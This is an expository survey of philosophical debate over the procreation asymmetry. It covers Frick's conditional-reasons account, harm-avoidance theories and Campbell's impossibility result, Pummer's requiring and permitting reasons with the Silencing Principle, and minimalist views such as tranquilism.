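Frick, who published a later version of his theory in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), thinks the problem comes from the idea that happiness is something to promote. If the aim is to maximize happiness in the world, it makes no difference whether we make existing people happier or add new happy people. Frick rejects this view because he thinks people's happiness matters only because the people themselves matter.

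He points out that we don't promote other values in this way. We have reasons to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create more people so that there could be more just relationships. Promises are similar. If you know you won't be able to walk your neighbor's dog tomorrow, you have a reason not to promise to, but being able to walk it is no reason to make the promise.

Frick explains both facts by saying that a promise creates a standard that you meet or fail to meet, and that without a promise there is no standard to fail. In his example about prudence, someone who climbs Mount Everest needs an oxygen mask, so not having a working one is a reason to stay at home, but having one is no reason to go.

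Creating a person also creates a standard that the person's life should be at least worth living. Zeke's creator is bound to fail it. Eve's creator would meet it, but someone who doesn't press her button doesn't fail it, because the standard doesn't apply unless Eve exists.

Frick admits that this idea of a standard is itself asymmetrical, so he can't simply assume that it applies to happiness. He first gives a separate argument that we have no reason to create Eve for the sake of her happiness:

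1. A person's happiness matters only because the person matters.
2. A person matters because of features that the person has, such as being able to fare well or badly.
3. Someone who never exists has no features.
4. So if Eve never exists, her lack of happiness is of no moral concern.
5. If we had a moral reason to create her for her happiness, ignoring it would be of moral concern.
6. So we have no such reason.

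Frick still has to explain why there is a reason not to create Zeke, who doesn't exist yet either. He says you have a reason, right now, to avoid the combination of creating someone and that person's life not being worth living. If you had a reason to give Zeke a decent life only once you had created him, it could not count against creating him. You can avoid the combination by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is good. Nobody can give Zeke a good life, so the only way to avoid it in his case is not to create him.

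Frick's theory also gives the usual answer about Clare, which many defenses of the asymmetry can't do. If you are going to make a promise to one of two people, and could keep it fully to the first but only partly to the second, you have a reason to choose the first. Likewise, if Clare is going to have a child, she has a reason to have the one whose life will go better. This reason applies only if she has a child, so she may also remain childless.

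Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, argues that the theory's comparisons with promises and justice don't support the asymmetry. Chappell raises a related objection to the comparison with promises. Breaking a promise is bad but keeping one is merely neutral, so if people are like promises, a human life can be bad or neutral but never good in itself. Chappell finds this view of humanity deeply disrespectful.

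Chappell's other criticism concerns step 4. Frick argues that a world without Eve contains nothing to regret. By the same reasoning, a world without Zeke contains nothing to be glad about, because Zeke has no features there either. But nobody would conclude that we have no reason to avoid creating him. Frick can reply that this reason comes from the world in which Zeke exists and suffers, but then a reason to create Eve could come from the world in which she exists and is happy.

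*Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Bykvist and Campbell think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones, but that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on another asymmetry, which Frick doesn't explain and which amounts to the same thing. They add that his way of stating the reason about Zeke doesn't help.

Frick recognizes this danger, since he criticizes the philosopher Melinda Roberts for the same fault. Roberts holds that a loss matters only if the person who suffers it exists, and that a gain matters only if it avoids such a loss. Frick objects that the only support for treating gains and losses differently is that doing so produces the asymmetry. His own theory has more support, because it connects procreation with promises and also handles Clare's case. But the six steps offer little to persuade someone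 who doubts that happiness is like a promise.

Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* uses a similar idea to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing, even though a happy life isn't better for them. He starts from a different asymmetry, about early death, and explains it by the idea that some things are good only under certain conditions.

### Who could complain?

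Another popular explanation is that Zeke could complain about being created, whereas Eve, if never created, would not exist to complain. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, calls such theories *harm-avoidance theories*. On these theories, there are two kinds of harm: being worse off than under another option (comparative harm), and having a bad life when another option would have meant never existing (existential harm). An act that results in neither is permissible, at least if we set aside matters such as lying and choices like Clare's between different happy children.

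These theories bear on the argument, made by some philosophers, that many people in rich countries shouldn't have children because of the resulting carbon emissions. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024) point out in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that such arguments count the harm the emissions do but give no weight to the child's good life.

A harm-avoidance theory could count only the complaints of people who actually exist, given what you do. Frick shows a problem with this view in a case where you must create either a person who will live in agony for 25 years or a different person who will live in agony for 50. Whichever person you create, only that person's complaint counts, so you should have created the other. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The parent trap*, find another problem with theories on which an act's rightness depends on whether you perform it. When some of the options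 are wrong, these theories can require people to create happy children, even if doing so involves a personal sacrifice.

It seems better to compare the harm that would result from each option and choose the option with the least. This gives the right answer about the two people in agony, and it also implies the asymmetry. Creating Zeke results in harm and not creating him doesn't, while no harm results from either creating Eve or not creating her.

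The trouble starts when there are more than two options. Campbell uses a version of a case by the philosopher Jacob Ross, in which the numbers stand for how well each person's life goes:

| | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | Never exists | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

We measure harm by comparing each person's welfare with the best they could have had. Under option 1, Anne has 1 but could have had 10, a harm of 9. Bob suffers no harm because he never exists. Under option 2, Anne has the best life available to her, but Bob has 10 and could have had 1,000, a harm of 990. Under option 3, Bob has the best life available to him, but Anne suffers a harm of 2,010.

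Minimizing total harm therefore means choosing option 1. But both people would have good lives under option 2, and Anne would be better off than under option 1. The only objection to option 2 is that Bob's life could have been even better. If he complained, we could reply that the only way to give him a better life was to make Anne's horrific. We could add that the theory's solution is for him never to exist, which he would hardly want.

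It is also strange that option 3 makes any difference. Without option 3, option 2 would harm nobody and we would have to choose it. Nobody thinks we should choose option 3, yet adding it makes creating Bob wrong. Philosophers call this the *problem of improvable lives*, because the theory implies that we should avoid creating good lives that could have been better.

### Which complaints are reasonable?

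In *Harms and objections*, McDermott (2019) tries to solve the problem by ignoring some complaints. On his theory, as Campbell explains it, a person can reasonably object to an option only if another option would be better for them and result in less total harm. Bob can't object to option 2, because the only option that is better for him results in 2,010 units of harm instead of 990. Anne can't object to it either, because no other option is better for her. We may therefore choose option 2.

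Unfortunately, we may also choose option 1. Anne would prefer option 2, but it results in more total harm than option 1, so her objection doesn't count. McDermott's theory lets us leave Anne with a life barely worth living when both she and Bob could have had much better ones.

Joe Horton's theory does better here. Roughly, he thinks a person who hasn't consented to an option can reasonably object to it if there is an alternative that meets four conditions:

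- It would be better for that person.
- It would give more total welfare to the people who exist under the chosen option.
- The total welfare of the people who would exist under it is greater than the total under the chosen option.
- Nobody could reasonably object to it.

Bob can't object to option 2 by pointing to option 3, because option 3 would lower the total from 20 to −1,000. Anne can object to options 1 and 3 by pointing to option 2. Option 2 is therefore the only permissible choice, which seems right.

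However, Thornley shows in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that a version of the problem comes back. Suppose you can create Gina alone with a welfare of 1, Gina and Hugo with 49 each, or Hugo alone with 100. If you create both, Hugo can object that he could have had 100, which is more than their combined 98. His objection rules out creating both, so if you create Gina with a welfare of 1, she can't object that she could have had 49. Horton's theory therefore lets you create one person whose life is barely good, but not two people whose lives are far better.

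Abelard Podgorski's theory has a different flaw. Suppose you can either give Gina a welfare of 100 or give her 0 and create Hugo with 2. The theory sensibly forbids the second option, which is much worse for Gina and does little for Hugo. But it permits that option if you could also create Hugo alone with a welfare of 1. This is because Podgorski excludes an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything that it beats. Giving Gina 0 and Hugo 2 beats creating Hugo alone with 1, because Hugo is better off. Giving Gina 100 doesn't beat creating Hugo alone, because nobody could complain about that choice when Hugo's life would be good and Gina would never exist.

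### Can any harm-avoidance theory succeed?

Campbell gives a case in which McDermott's and Horton's theories both go badly wrong:

| | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | Never exists |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

Only option 2 gives everyone a life worth living. Yet both theories permit option 1, which creates nobody but a miserable Ella.

On McDermott's theory, Ella can't use option 2 to object to option 1, because option 1 harms her by 10, while option 2 harms Fred by 999, since he could have had 1,000. On Horton's theory, nobody can reasonably object to option 3, because it has by far the highest total. Fred can therefore use option 3 to object to option 2, which means Ella can't use option 2 to object to option 1. Campbell calls it "absurdly sadistic" to allow someone to create only a bad life when they could have created only good ones.

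He then proves that no harm-avoidance theory can avoid every problem of this kind. The proof shows that these five conditions can't all be true:

1. **Harmless Permission:** An option that results in no comparative or existential harm is permissible.
2. **No Dilemmas:** At least one of the options is permissible.
3. **Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition:** It is wrong to choose an option in which everyone's life is bad if another option would give the same people, and some extra people, equally good lives.
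4. **Less-Improvable Life Acceptance:** Suppose an option harms at most one person, and a second option would be even worse for that person. If you don't have to choose the second option when these are the only two, adding more options can't mean that you have to choose it.
5. **Limit Permissible Harm:** A permissible option can't harm unlimitedly more people than the alternatives while also harming each of them by unlimitedly more.

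We can see why they conflict by replacing Fred with an enormous crowd of people who would each have 1 under option 2 and a vastly better life under option 3. At first, only options 1 and 3 are available. Ella's life is bad either way, but option 1 is better for her and harms nobody, so Harmless Permission allows you to choose it over option 3.

When option 2 is added, Less-Improvable Life Acceptance implies that you still don't have to choose option 3. No Dilemmas implies that at least one option is permissible, so option 1 or option 2 must be. But option 1 leaves Ella miserable when she and the crowd could all have had good lives, which Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition forbids. Option 2 deprives each member of the crowd of a far better life, which Limit Permissible Harm forbids if the crowd and the loss are large enough. The five conditions therefore can't all be true.

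A defender of harm-avoidance has to give up one of the other four conditions. Campbell thinks the worst choice is to call the case a dilemma in which every option is wrong, because there seems to be no independent reason to think so. Permitting option 1 is nearly as bad, since it allows someone to create a miserable Ella for no good reason.

A defender who gave up Less-Improvable Life Acceptance could require option 3, but that would mean lowering Ella from −9 to −10 because she could have had 1. Someone might say that the crowd's happiness cancels the reason against option 3, while nothing cancels the reason against option 1. Campbell replies that this reasoning could also require us to create a happy person when all else is equal, which the asymmetry denies.

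He thinks it would be less bad to give up Limit Permissible Harm and require option 2 however large the crowd is. A defender could say that people who will exist whatever we do have absolute priority over people whose lives will be good if we create them. Campbell objects with another case, in which Josie already exists and could have a welfare of 100 with nobody else created, 101 with a new crowd at 1 each, or 99 with the same crowd at 99 each. Absolute priority for Josie would require us to give her 101 and leave the crowd with lives barely worth living. Campbell thinks this is wrong even if only one new person would be created.

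A defender could avoid this result by giving priority only to people whose lives would otherwise be bad. Ella would then have priority, but Josie, whose life is excellent under every option, would not. This seems to be the best reply available, but it is still demanding. The defender would have to give Ella a life just above zero rather than one just below it, even if a billion other people then had barely good lives instead of wonderful ones.

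The alternative is to give up Harmless Permission. One reason Campbell mentions for doing so is that Harman and Shiffrin count pain as a harm even when the person would have been no better off otherwise. On their view, option 1 harms Ella even if the only alternative is option 3. But Campbell doubts that this would save the asymmetry. If we are never required to create happy people, it is hard to see how we could be required to make Ella's bad life worse in order to create them. And any theory on which we are not required to do this will conflict with the other four conditions.

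The theorem therefore gives us some reason to doubt the asymmetry as well as theories of harm. It doesn't refute the judgments about Eve and Zeke, since a defender can keep them by accepting an unwelcome conclusion in unusual cases like Ella's. Those who reject the asymmetry also face an unwelcome conclusion in her case. Total utilitarians, for instance, would say that if options 1 and 3 were the only ones, we would have to make Ella even more miserable so that Fred could be happy.

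### A weaker reason to create happy people

McMahan, who gave the asymmetry its name, now rejects half of it. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (McMahan, 2024), he says that there is a moral reason to create people because their lives would be good, but that it is weaker than the reason not to create people whose lives would be equally bad. He ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest, assuming that the harms and benefits are the same size:

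1. The reason not to harm someone who will exist anyway.
2. The reason not to create someone who will suffer the same harm.
3. The reason to benefit someone who will exist anyway.
4. The reason to create someone who will enjoy the same benefit.

McMahan thinks the first two are equally strong or nearly so, because suffering is about as bad whether or not the victim could have been better off. Benefits are different because an existing person who doesn't get one is worse off, while nobody is worse off if we don't create Eve. The reason to create her is therefore weaker than the reason to give an existing person the same happiness.

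McMahan offers this only as a sketch. To support the idea that future goods matter, he describes a couple who know that any child they conceive now will have almost no sense of smell. If the woman took medication for six weeks first, they would have a different child who could enjoy food more. Most people think they should wait, which suggests that the extra enjoyment gives them a reason to wait. But Frick can also explain this case by saying that the reason applies only if they have a child at all.

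McMahan admits that his view has counterintuitive results, and one of them makes Frick's view look better. Most people think the reason to create a happier child instead of a less happy one is stronger than the reason to create a happy child instead of nobody. McMahan's view seems to imply the opposite. Creating Bobby instead of Amy avoids 6 months of suffering, while creating Bobby instead of nobody produces 60 years of happiness.

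A more serious worry is what Gustaf Arrhenius calls a "Sadistic Conclusion". Suppose suffering counts twice as much as happiness. Someone with 30 years of happiness and 20 years of suffering has a life worth living, but it scores 30 − 40 = −10, so it would be wrong to create them. Creating a hundred such people would score −1,000, while creating one person with nothing but 20 years of suffering would score only −40. So there would be a stronger reason not to create the hundred people with worthwhile lives than not to create the one who only suffers. McMahan believes there are ways to argue that his view doesn't lead to this result, but he doesn't give them in the 2024 paper.

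He still considers this the most plausible view of procreation. After decades of work on the subject, he thinks our common beliefs about creating people probably can't all be true.

Chappell also accepts that we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones. He considers a choice between greatly improving the life of Ann, whose welfare is close to zero, and creating Ben, whose welfare would equal Ann's gain. It seems clear that we should help Ann, and Roberts takes this to support the asymmetry. Chappell thinks we favor Ann mainly because she is badly off, which isn't true of someone who doesn't exist. He finds the answer less clear if we replace Ann with Annabelle, who is already very happy. People who would still favor Annabelle may think we should give extra weight to those who will exist anyway. On that view, Ben's happiness would still matter, though less than Annabelle's.

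### Treating happiness and misery alike

Total utilitarians go further than McMahan and Chappell. They hold that creating a person with a certain amount of welfare is as good as adding the same amount to an existing person's life, and that the reason to create happiness is as strong as the reason to prevent an equal amount of misery. If Eve's life is as good as Zeke's is bad, we have as much reason to press her button as not to press his. Because total utilitarians give happiness and misery equal weight, they don't have to explain why the two would count differently.

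It also requires large changes in how people think. Frick quotes the philosopher John Broome's example of making roads safer. The people we save will have children and grandchildren, and the total welfare of these descendants will usually be much greater than that of the people we saved. Counting it would make road safety enormously more valuable, but in practice we ignore it. Broome argued for almost fifteen years against the intuition that adding people is neutral, and admitted that he still felt drawn to it.

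Total utilitarians can't rely on Chappell's point about the burdens of having children as he does. He thinks people may refuse to have children because they have a special right to decide what happens to their own bodies and lives. On the total view, what parents give up matters only as a loss of welfare, weighed against everyone else's gains. If a child's 80 happy years would outweigh everything its parents had to give up, and nobody else would be affected, the couple would do wrong by not having the child.

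## Can happiness justify the pain in the same life?

Few people would tell this couple that they must have the child, or that having it would be wrong because it will one day fall ill. To avoid both conclusions, a theory has to let happiness help make it permissible to create Amy without making it obligatory to create Eve.

McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, distinguished two functions that the good things in a life could have. They could be a reason to create the life, which he called their reason-giving function, and they could offset the bad things in it, which he called their canceling function. If they do both, there is a reason to create happy people. If they do neither, every pain counts against creating a life and nothing in it counts in favor, which is roughly Benatar's view. People who accept the procreation asymmetry and also think it is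 fine to have children seem to believe that the good things offset the bad without being a reason to create the life. McMahan called this "strikingly ad hoc", because benefits to existing people have both functions. He didn't know why creating people should be different, and he thought nobody had tried to explain it.

### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

Pummer offers an explanation based on a distinction that the philosopher Joshua Gert drew in 2003. A *requiring reason* can make an act obligatory. A *permitting reason* can make an act permissible despite reasons against it, but can't make it obligatory.

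Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, had already used this distinction to state the asymmetry. He held that the happiness of a possible child gives no requiring reason to create it, though creating it might still be praiseworthy. If there were such a requiring reason, he thought, anyone who stayed childless without considering the happiness their children would have had would be failing to be conscientious, because conscientious people consider the moral reasons that bear on their choices. Most of his readers had presumably done this many times, and he saw nothing wrong with it.

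Permitting reasons are also familiar outside procreation. Suppose a boulder is about to crush a stranger. If you can stop it by pressing a button, you must. If you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path and losing them, you still have a strong requiring reason to save the stranger, but the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, so you may do either. If saving the stranger would only muddy your shoes, your permitting reason would be too weak to excuse you.

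Pummer turns this into a general rule. An act is wrong if and only if there is an alternative that the requiring reasons favor overall, and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to make up for this. The rule compares an act with each alternative separately, so an act that loses to even one alternative is wrong. He then makes three claims about creating people:

1. The suffering in a life gives a requiring reason not to create it, and more suffering gives a stronger reason.
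2. The happiness in a life gives no requiring reason to create it.
3. The happiness in a life gives a permitting reason to create it instead of choosing an alternative with less happiness, and a bigger difference gives a stronger reason.

All three come from asking what someone could say for or against an act from a particular individual's point of view. If you create Amy, she can complain about her 6 months of suffering and be grateful for her 60 years of happiness. If you don't create her, nobody can complain. Pummer thinks that complaints can make an act wrong, whereas the prospect of gratitude only counts in favor of an act. He doesn't think it would be even slightly unkind or irrational to leave Eve uncreated, though it might be unkind to refuse an existing person a favor that required no sacrifice from you.

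Someone could object that this only replaces one asymmetry with another, between complaints and gratitude. Pummer replies that many people find this second asymmetry compelling as a view of wrongness in general, which makes his theory less ad hoc than McMahan feared. But in the boulder case your permission comes from what you would lose, while in Amy's case it comes from a benefit to the person who suffers. Shiffrin's gold cubes story is closer to Amy's case, and in that story a large benefit doesn't seem to permit Wealthy to break someone's arm.

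McMahan's distinction between means and side effects helps a little. Most people think it wrong to hurt someone without their consent as a *means* of giving them an equal benefit. He thinks it is at least arguably permissible to give them the benefit while foreseeing that the harm will come with it. Amy's suffering is a side effect of creating her, so her creator doesn't use it to make her happy. But Unlucky's broken arm is a side effect too. To permit creating Amy but not harming Unlucky, Pummer would have to point out how much more Amy gains, or simply insist that creating her is more obviously permissible.

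### When Bobby is available

The first two claims alone would forbid creating Amy, since only her suffering would count. The third claim adds a permitting reason based on her 60 years of happiness, which Pummer considers strong enough to justify 6 months of suffering. Zara's one month of happiness is presumably too little to justify the same suffering, and Zeke has no happiness.

Now suppose you could also create Bobby, who would be just as happy as Amy but never suffer. Pummer's rule compares the options in pairs:

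- **Amy or nobody:** Amy's suffering counts against creating her, but her happiness makes it permissible.
- **Bobby or nobody:** Nothing counts against creating Bobby and nothing requires it, so you may do either.
- **Amy or Bobby:** Amy's suffering is a requiring reason to create Bobby instead. She would be no happier than he would, so there is no permitting reason to choose her over him.

Creating Amy is a worse option than creating Bobby, so it is wrong, although it would be permissible if Bobby couldn't be created. This is the usual judgment about non-identity cases, and it doesn't imply that anyone must create Bobby. Harman also counts Amy's suffering against creating her, but she doesn't distinguish permitting reasons from requiring ones. Pummer thinks that without this distinction, we can avoid anti-natalism only by saying that happiness gives a requiring reason to create people.

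He leaves open whether creating Amy would wrong *her*. Her complaint about her suffering makes the act wrong, but she would still be glad of her life overall. If she isn't wronged, then an act can be wrong because of how it affects a particular person without wronging that person.

Pummer also varies Bobby's life:

| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May you create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | No |
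| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, 1 month of suffering | No |
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 40 years of happiness, 1 month of suffering | Unsettled |

In the last row, Amy would suffer for 5 months longer than Bobby but would also have 20 more years of happiness, which gives us a permitting reason to choose her. Pummer doesn't say whether this reason is strong enough to make choosing her permissible. He warns against settling the question by asking whether we may create someone with 20 years of happiness and 5 months of suffering, because that person would have all 20 years, whereas here the 20 years are a difference between two people. He does think that some difference in happiness would be large enough, so on his theory we don't always have to create whoever would suffer least.

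If you could create Amy with either 40 or 60 years of happiness and no suffering, the three claims would permit both, although it seems wrong to give her only 40. Pummer therefore adds a fourth claim, that there is a requiring reason to give the same person more happiness rather than less. Amy could complain about getting 40 years, because *she* could have had 60.

The fourth claim causes trouble in a kind of case that Parfit described to the philosopher Larry Temkin in the 1980s. The numbers stand for how well each life goes:

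| | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 50 | Never exists |
| Option B | Never exists | 100 | 50 |
| Option C | 50 | Never exists | 100 |

Amy's complaint about C favors A over C, Bobby's complaint about A favors B over A, and Carley's complaint about B favors C over B. Every option loses to another one, so Pummer's rule seems to make all of them wrong, even though everyone would have a good life. One solution is to permit the options that lose by the least, which here means all three. Pummer mentions other solutions and doesn't choose between them. Like the harm-avoidance theories that Campbell criticizes, Pummer's theory is much easier to apply when there are only a few options.

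### Happiness in somebody else's life

People accept pain at the dentist because they expect to be better off later, but it would be strange to put one person through that pain for someone else's benefit. Pummer's case of Albert and Zara tests whether this difference matters when we create people. Pressing a button would create both Albert, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and Zara, who in this version would have 6 months of suffering and no happiness. The total happiness and suffering are the same as in Amy's life, but many people who would create Amy would refuse to press this button.

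A simple explanation is that only Zara's own happiness could justify her suffering. But then it would be wrong to create billions of very happy people on a distant planet if this also meant creating one person whose life would be slightly worse than no life at all. Pummer calls this conclusion "Different-Lives Antinatalism" and finds it implausibly extreme, though not as bad as forbidding Amy's creation. He concludes that happiness can sometimes justify suffering in another person's life, but justifies suffering in the same life more easily.

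He even suspects that it could be permissible to create Zeke, with his 60 years of suffering, if this were an unavoidable side effect of creating billions of very happy people. But he doesn't think it would be permissible if the others were only marginally happy, no matter how many there were. So on his view, the happiness of different people adds up only to some extent.

The claim that we may create Zeke is hard to accept. When we let one existing person suffer to help many others, the others would usually lose something if we refused. If we refused in this case, nobody would lose anything, because the billions of other people would never exist. Yet if other people's happiness can never justify creating a miserable person, it is hard to see how creating any large population could be permissible, since a few of its members would almost certainly have miserable lives.

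Risk raises much the same question. Suppose pressing a button has a 99% chance of giving Amy 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and a 1% chance of giving her 6 months of suffering and no happiness. Pummer follows the philosopher Teruji Thomas in weighing the chances themselves. The small chance of suffering gives a weak requiring reason not to press the button, and the large chance of happiness gives a strong permitting reason to press it. Pummer rejects the argument that we shouldn't press it because doing so would probably be permissible but optional and might be wrong. That reasoning would rule out almost any risk of a bad life.

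This seems right for a single press. But if somebody pressed the button a million times, creating a different person each time, about 10,000 of them would only suffer, with no happiness in their own lives to justify it. So anyone who accepts the risk on a large scale also has to accept that happiness in some lives can justify suffering in others. Weinberg denies this, and instead justifies the risk by the parents' interest in having children.

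Even within one life, happiness may come too late to compensate for pain. McMahan argues that an infant has almost no interest in what happens to it at 30, because it has few psychological connections to the adult it will become. On his view, happiness at 30 can't compensate someone for pain in infancy, although pleasures of the same day or week can. If Amy's 6 months of suffering came right after her birth, with no pleasure near them, he might therefore see her case as more like Zara's. On Pummer's theory, happiness counts equally whenever it comes.

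### Saving Fred's toe

On the view described so far, Amy's happiness permits her creation without weakening the reason against it. Pummer came to think this view was incomplete. Suppose pressing a red button would create Amy and also stop Fred, who already exists, from breaking his toe. Pummer thinks you must press it. But on this view, the requiring reason not to create Amy is stronger than the requiring reason to help Fred, because her 6 months of suffering is worse than a broken toe. Her happiness would permit you to press the button, but you would also be permitted to let Fred break his toe.

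To avoid this result, Pummer adds the Silencing Principle. When Amy's happiness gives a permitting reason to create her rather than choose some alternative, it also weakens or removes the requiring reason her suffering gives to choose that alternative. Fred's toe is then the only thing that matters, so you must press the button.

He says a question from Tomi Francis at his Parfit Memorial Lecture in June 2024 helped him see the need for this. The lecture handout had a rule against counting the same complaint twice, but did not mention silencing.

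Not everyone will share Pummer's judgment about the toe. Creating a person is serious, and someone might think we should be free to refuse even when refusing leaves somebody else slightly worse off. But if Amy's suffering counted fully against creating her, it would be permissible to let Fred suffer much worse injuries than a broken toe to avoid creating a person who would be very glad to exist.

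The case gets stranger if there is also a green button, which would create Bobby with 60 years of happiness and no suffering but wouldn't help Fred. Amy would be no happier than Bobby, so her happiness doesn't weaken the reason to choose him instead. Pressing the red button is therefore wrong. But creating nobody is also wrong, because there is more reason to press the red button, which would save Fred's toe. So you have to press the green button, even though it does nothing for Fred and pressing it would be optional if the red button didn't exist.

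Pummer finds this result plausible. But some people like his theory because it never requires them to create someone just for that person's happiness, and this result will bother them. He mentions a revised principle on which Amy's suffering stops counting against creating her only if her happiness justifies choosing her over *every* alternative, including Bobby. Creating nobody would then be permissible, which seems better.

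Under the Silencing Principle, only a person's own happiness can weaken the reason against creating them. Suppose you must press one of two buttons. The first creates Amy, with 6 months of suffering and no happiness. The second creates Bobby, with 3 years of suffering and no happiness, and 100 other people with 100 years of happiness each. Pummer thinks the happiness of the 100 people may permit you to press the second button. But their happiness doesn't weaken the reason Bobby's suffering gives you to press the first, so you aren't required to press the second.

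### Less happiness without more suffering

Pummer's solution to the non-identity problem relies on suffering, so it doesn't work when the less fortunate person would just be happy for less time. If Amy would have 40 years of happiness, Bobby would have 60, and neither would suffer, his claims imply that you may create either one. Many people think it would be wrong to create Amy instead of Bobby.

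Pummer replies that we probably aren't imagining the case properly, because we tend to picture an ordinary person who has the usual troubles and dies at 40. He says we should instead picture an adult who appears on a distant planet, enjoys food, scenery and mathematics, is never in pain or even bored, and is perfectly content to live only 40 years. He thinks most people attracted to the procreation asymmetry will then stop thinking it wrong to create her.

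Amy might also have a complaint about getting too little happiness, even if she never suffered. Harman and Aaron hold versions of this view. Pummer objects that it would be too restrictive. In Pummer's example, opening your fridge to get a slice of watermelon would create someone in a remote place who would live for one pleasant day and die peacefully watching the sunset. If this person would have a strong enough complaint about such a short life, you would have to leave the fridge closed. Pummer thinks you may open it, and suggests an unusually short-lived goat for readers who find the case hard to imagine.

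On Frick's theory, we should create Bobby if we create anyone. Pummer replies that no particular individual could object to our creating Amy, so Frick has to appeal to something other than individual complaints. That may be a good reason for Frick to make that appeal, rather than an objection to his theory.

A failure of imagination is a less plausible explanation if both people would also suffer for 6 months. Most people still think we should create Bobby, and here Pummer can use the Silencing Principle to agree. Bobby's extra 20 years of happiness weaken the reason against creating him instead of Amy, but not the reason against creating her instead of him, so creating Amy is wrong.

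This gives the right answer, but for an odd reason. Suppose the only suffering in each life were a single pinprick. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to create Amy, yet creating her would be permissible if neither life contained a pinprick. The reason to choose Bobby also couldn't be stronger than the reason to spare Amy a pinprick. If creating Amy would save Fred's toe and creating Bobby wouldn't, it would be permissible to create Amy, even though Bobby would have 20 more years of happiness. Most people who think we should choose Bobby surely think so because of those 20 years.

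Pummer applies the theory to a choice about investing in vaccines. If we don't invest, many future people will die at 40. If we do, an equal number of different people will exist instead and die at 60. Longer lives usually contain more suffering as well as more happiness, so he supposes that the shorter lives contain 40 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, and the longer lives 60 years and 9 months. If the extra 20 years of happiness can silence more than 3 months of suffering, we should invest. But the strength of our reason to invest would again depend on how much suffering the shorter lives contain, and not directly on the extra 20 years.

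### What happy future people can justify

On Pummer's view, there is strong moral pressure to deal with climate change and prevent many kinds of civilizational collapse, because these could cause a great deal of suffering, but there is none to colonize space if the only result would be more happiness. He accepts that there are moral reasons to avoid extinction, but denies that the happiness of people who might live in the future is one of them. In his concluding statement, he adds that this happiness can still help *permit* us to bring about such a future, because the people in it would have something to say in its favor.

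The permission may be broader than it sounds. Suppose we could either save 100 existing people or use the same resources to try to create 10²⁰ happy people in the far future. Pummer finds it plausible that we could let the 100 die if we were very likely to succeed. He leaves this open if the chance of success is only one in a billion, and he says his theory doesn't depend on either answer. Still, it would be surprising if the happiness of people who would have no complaint about not being created could make it permissible not to save people who already exist. To avoid this, Pummer could say that the happiness of the people we create helps to justify only the suffering involved in creating them.

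### How much happiness is enough?

Pummer doesn't specify how much happiness is needed to justify a given amount of suffering. He says readers who doubt that 60 years of happiness can justify 6 months of suffering can increase the happiness or reduce the suffering in the example. But he warns that the more happiness they require relative to suffering, the closer they come to forbidding the creation of any life that contains pain.

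Amy's case is easy because she would suffer for less than 1% of her life. We can infer little from it about a life with 30 years of happiness and 20 of suffering, which would be wrong to create if suffering counted double. Pummer's claims don't settle whether it does.

McMahan leaned toward a stricter standard, under which it would be wrong to create some people whose lives would be worth living. If goods fully cancel equal evils, it can be permissible to create someone whose life is only just worth living. But he noted that in ordinary life we often can't justify harming people by giving them an equal benefit, which suggests that a good doesn't fully cancel an equal evil. He compared this with Frances Kamm's suggestion that we shouldn't create people at will unless we have good reason to expect them to live a certain number of years with some degree of health and welfare.

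Two people could therefore accept all of Pummer's claims and still disagree about most real lives. One might require only slightly more happiness than suffering, and the other might require a thousand times as much, which would rule out nearly everyone. Pummer has reason to reject the second standard because he finds it implausible to forbid lives like Amy's, but this leaves many standards between the two.

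Measuring suffering in years also ignores its intensity. Someone who would create Amy if she had a mild backache for 6 months might refuse if she were tortured for 6 months, even if a thousand years of happiness followed.

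## Is there suffering that no happiness can make up for?

A person who would refuse to create Amy if she were tortured, however happy she was afterwards, thinks that some suffering is too bad for happiness to make up for. Some theories go further and imply that happiness can't make up for any suffering, because happiness is only relief from something bad. Supporters of both ideas call them *suffering-focused ethics*, but only the second implies that happiness can't make up for the ordinary Amy's 6 months of suffering, which never come close to torture.

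### Happiness as relief

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) develops an idea he finds in Buddhism and Epicurus. In his view, an experience is bad when it contains a craving, which is a conscious need to change something about the experience. Smokers who long for a cigarette have a craving, and so do people whose shoes pinch. An experience without cravings is as good as an experience can be. Intense pleasure qualifies because it drives small discomforts out of our minds, but Gloor thinks deep meditation and absorption in music are equally good. He adds that dreamless sleep and nonexistence are no worse, since they contain no cravings either.

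On this scale, zero is the highest score. If Eve never craved anything, her 60 years would be perfect, but creating nobody would be just as good. Amy's happy years would also score zero at best, and her 6 months of suffering would score below zero, so it would be better not to create her. Benatar reaches the same conclusion about Amy, but he agrees that her happiness is good for her once she exists.

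Tranquilism is one of the theories that Ajantaival (2021) calls *minimalist* in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*. These theories all hold that nothing is good in itself and that less of some bad thing is better, whether that is craving, pain, frustrated preferences or unmet needs. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* describes an Epicurean version in which states of mind differ only in how disturbed they are, and even joy is the removal of mental pain.

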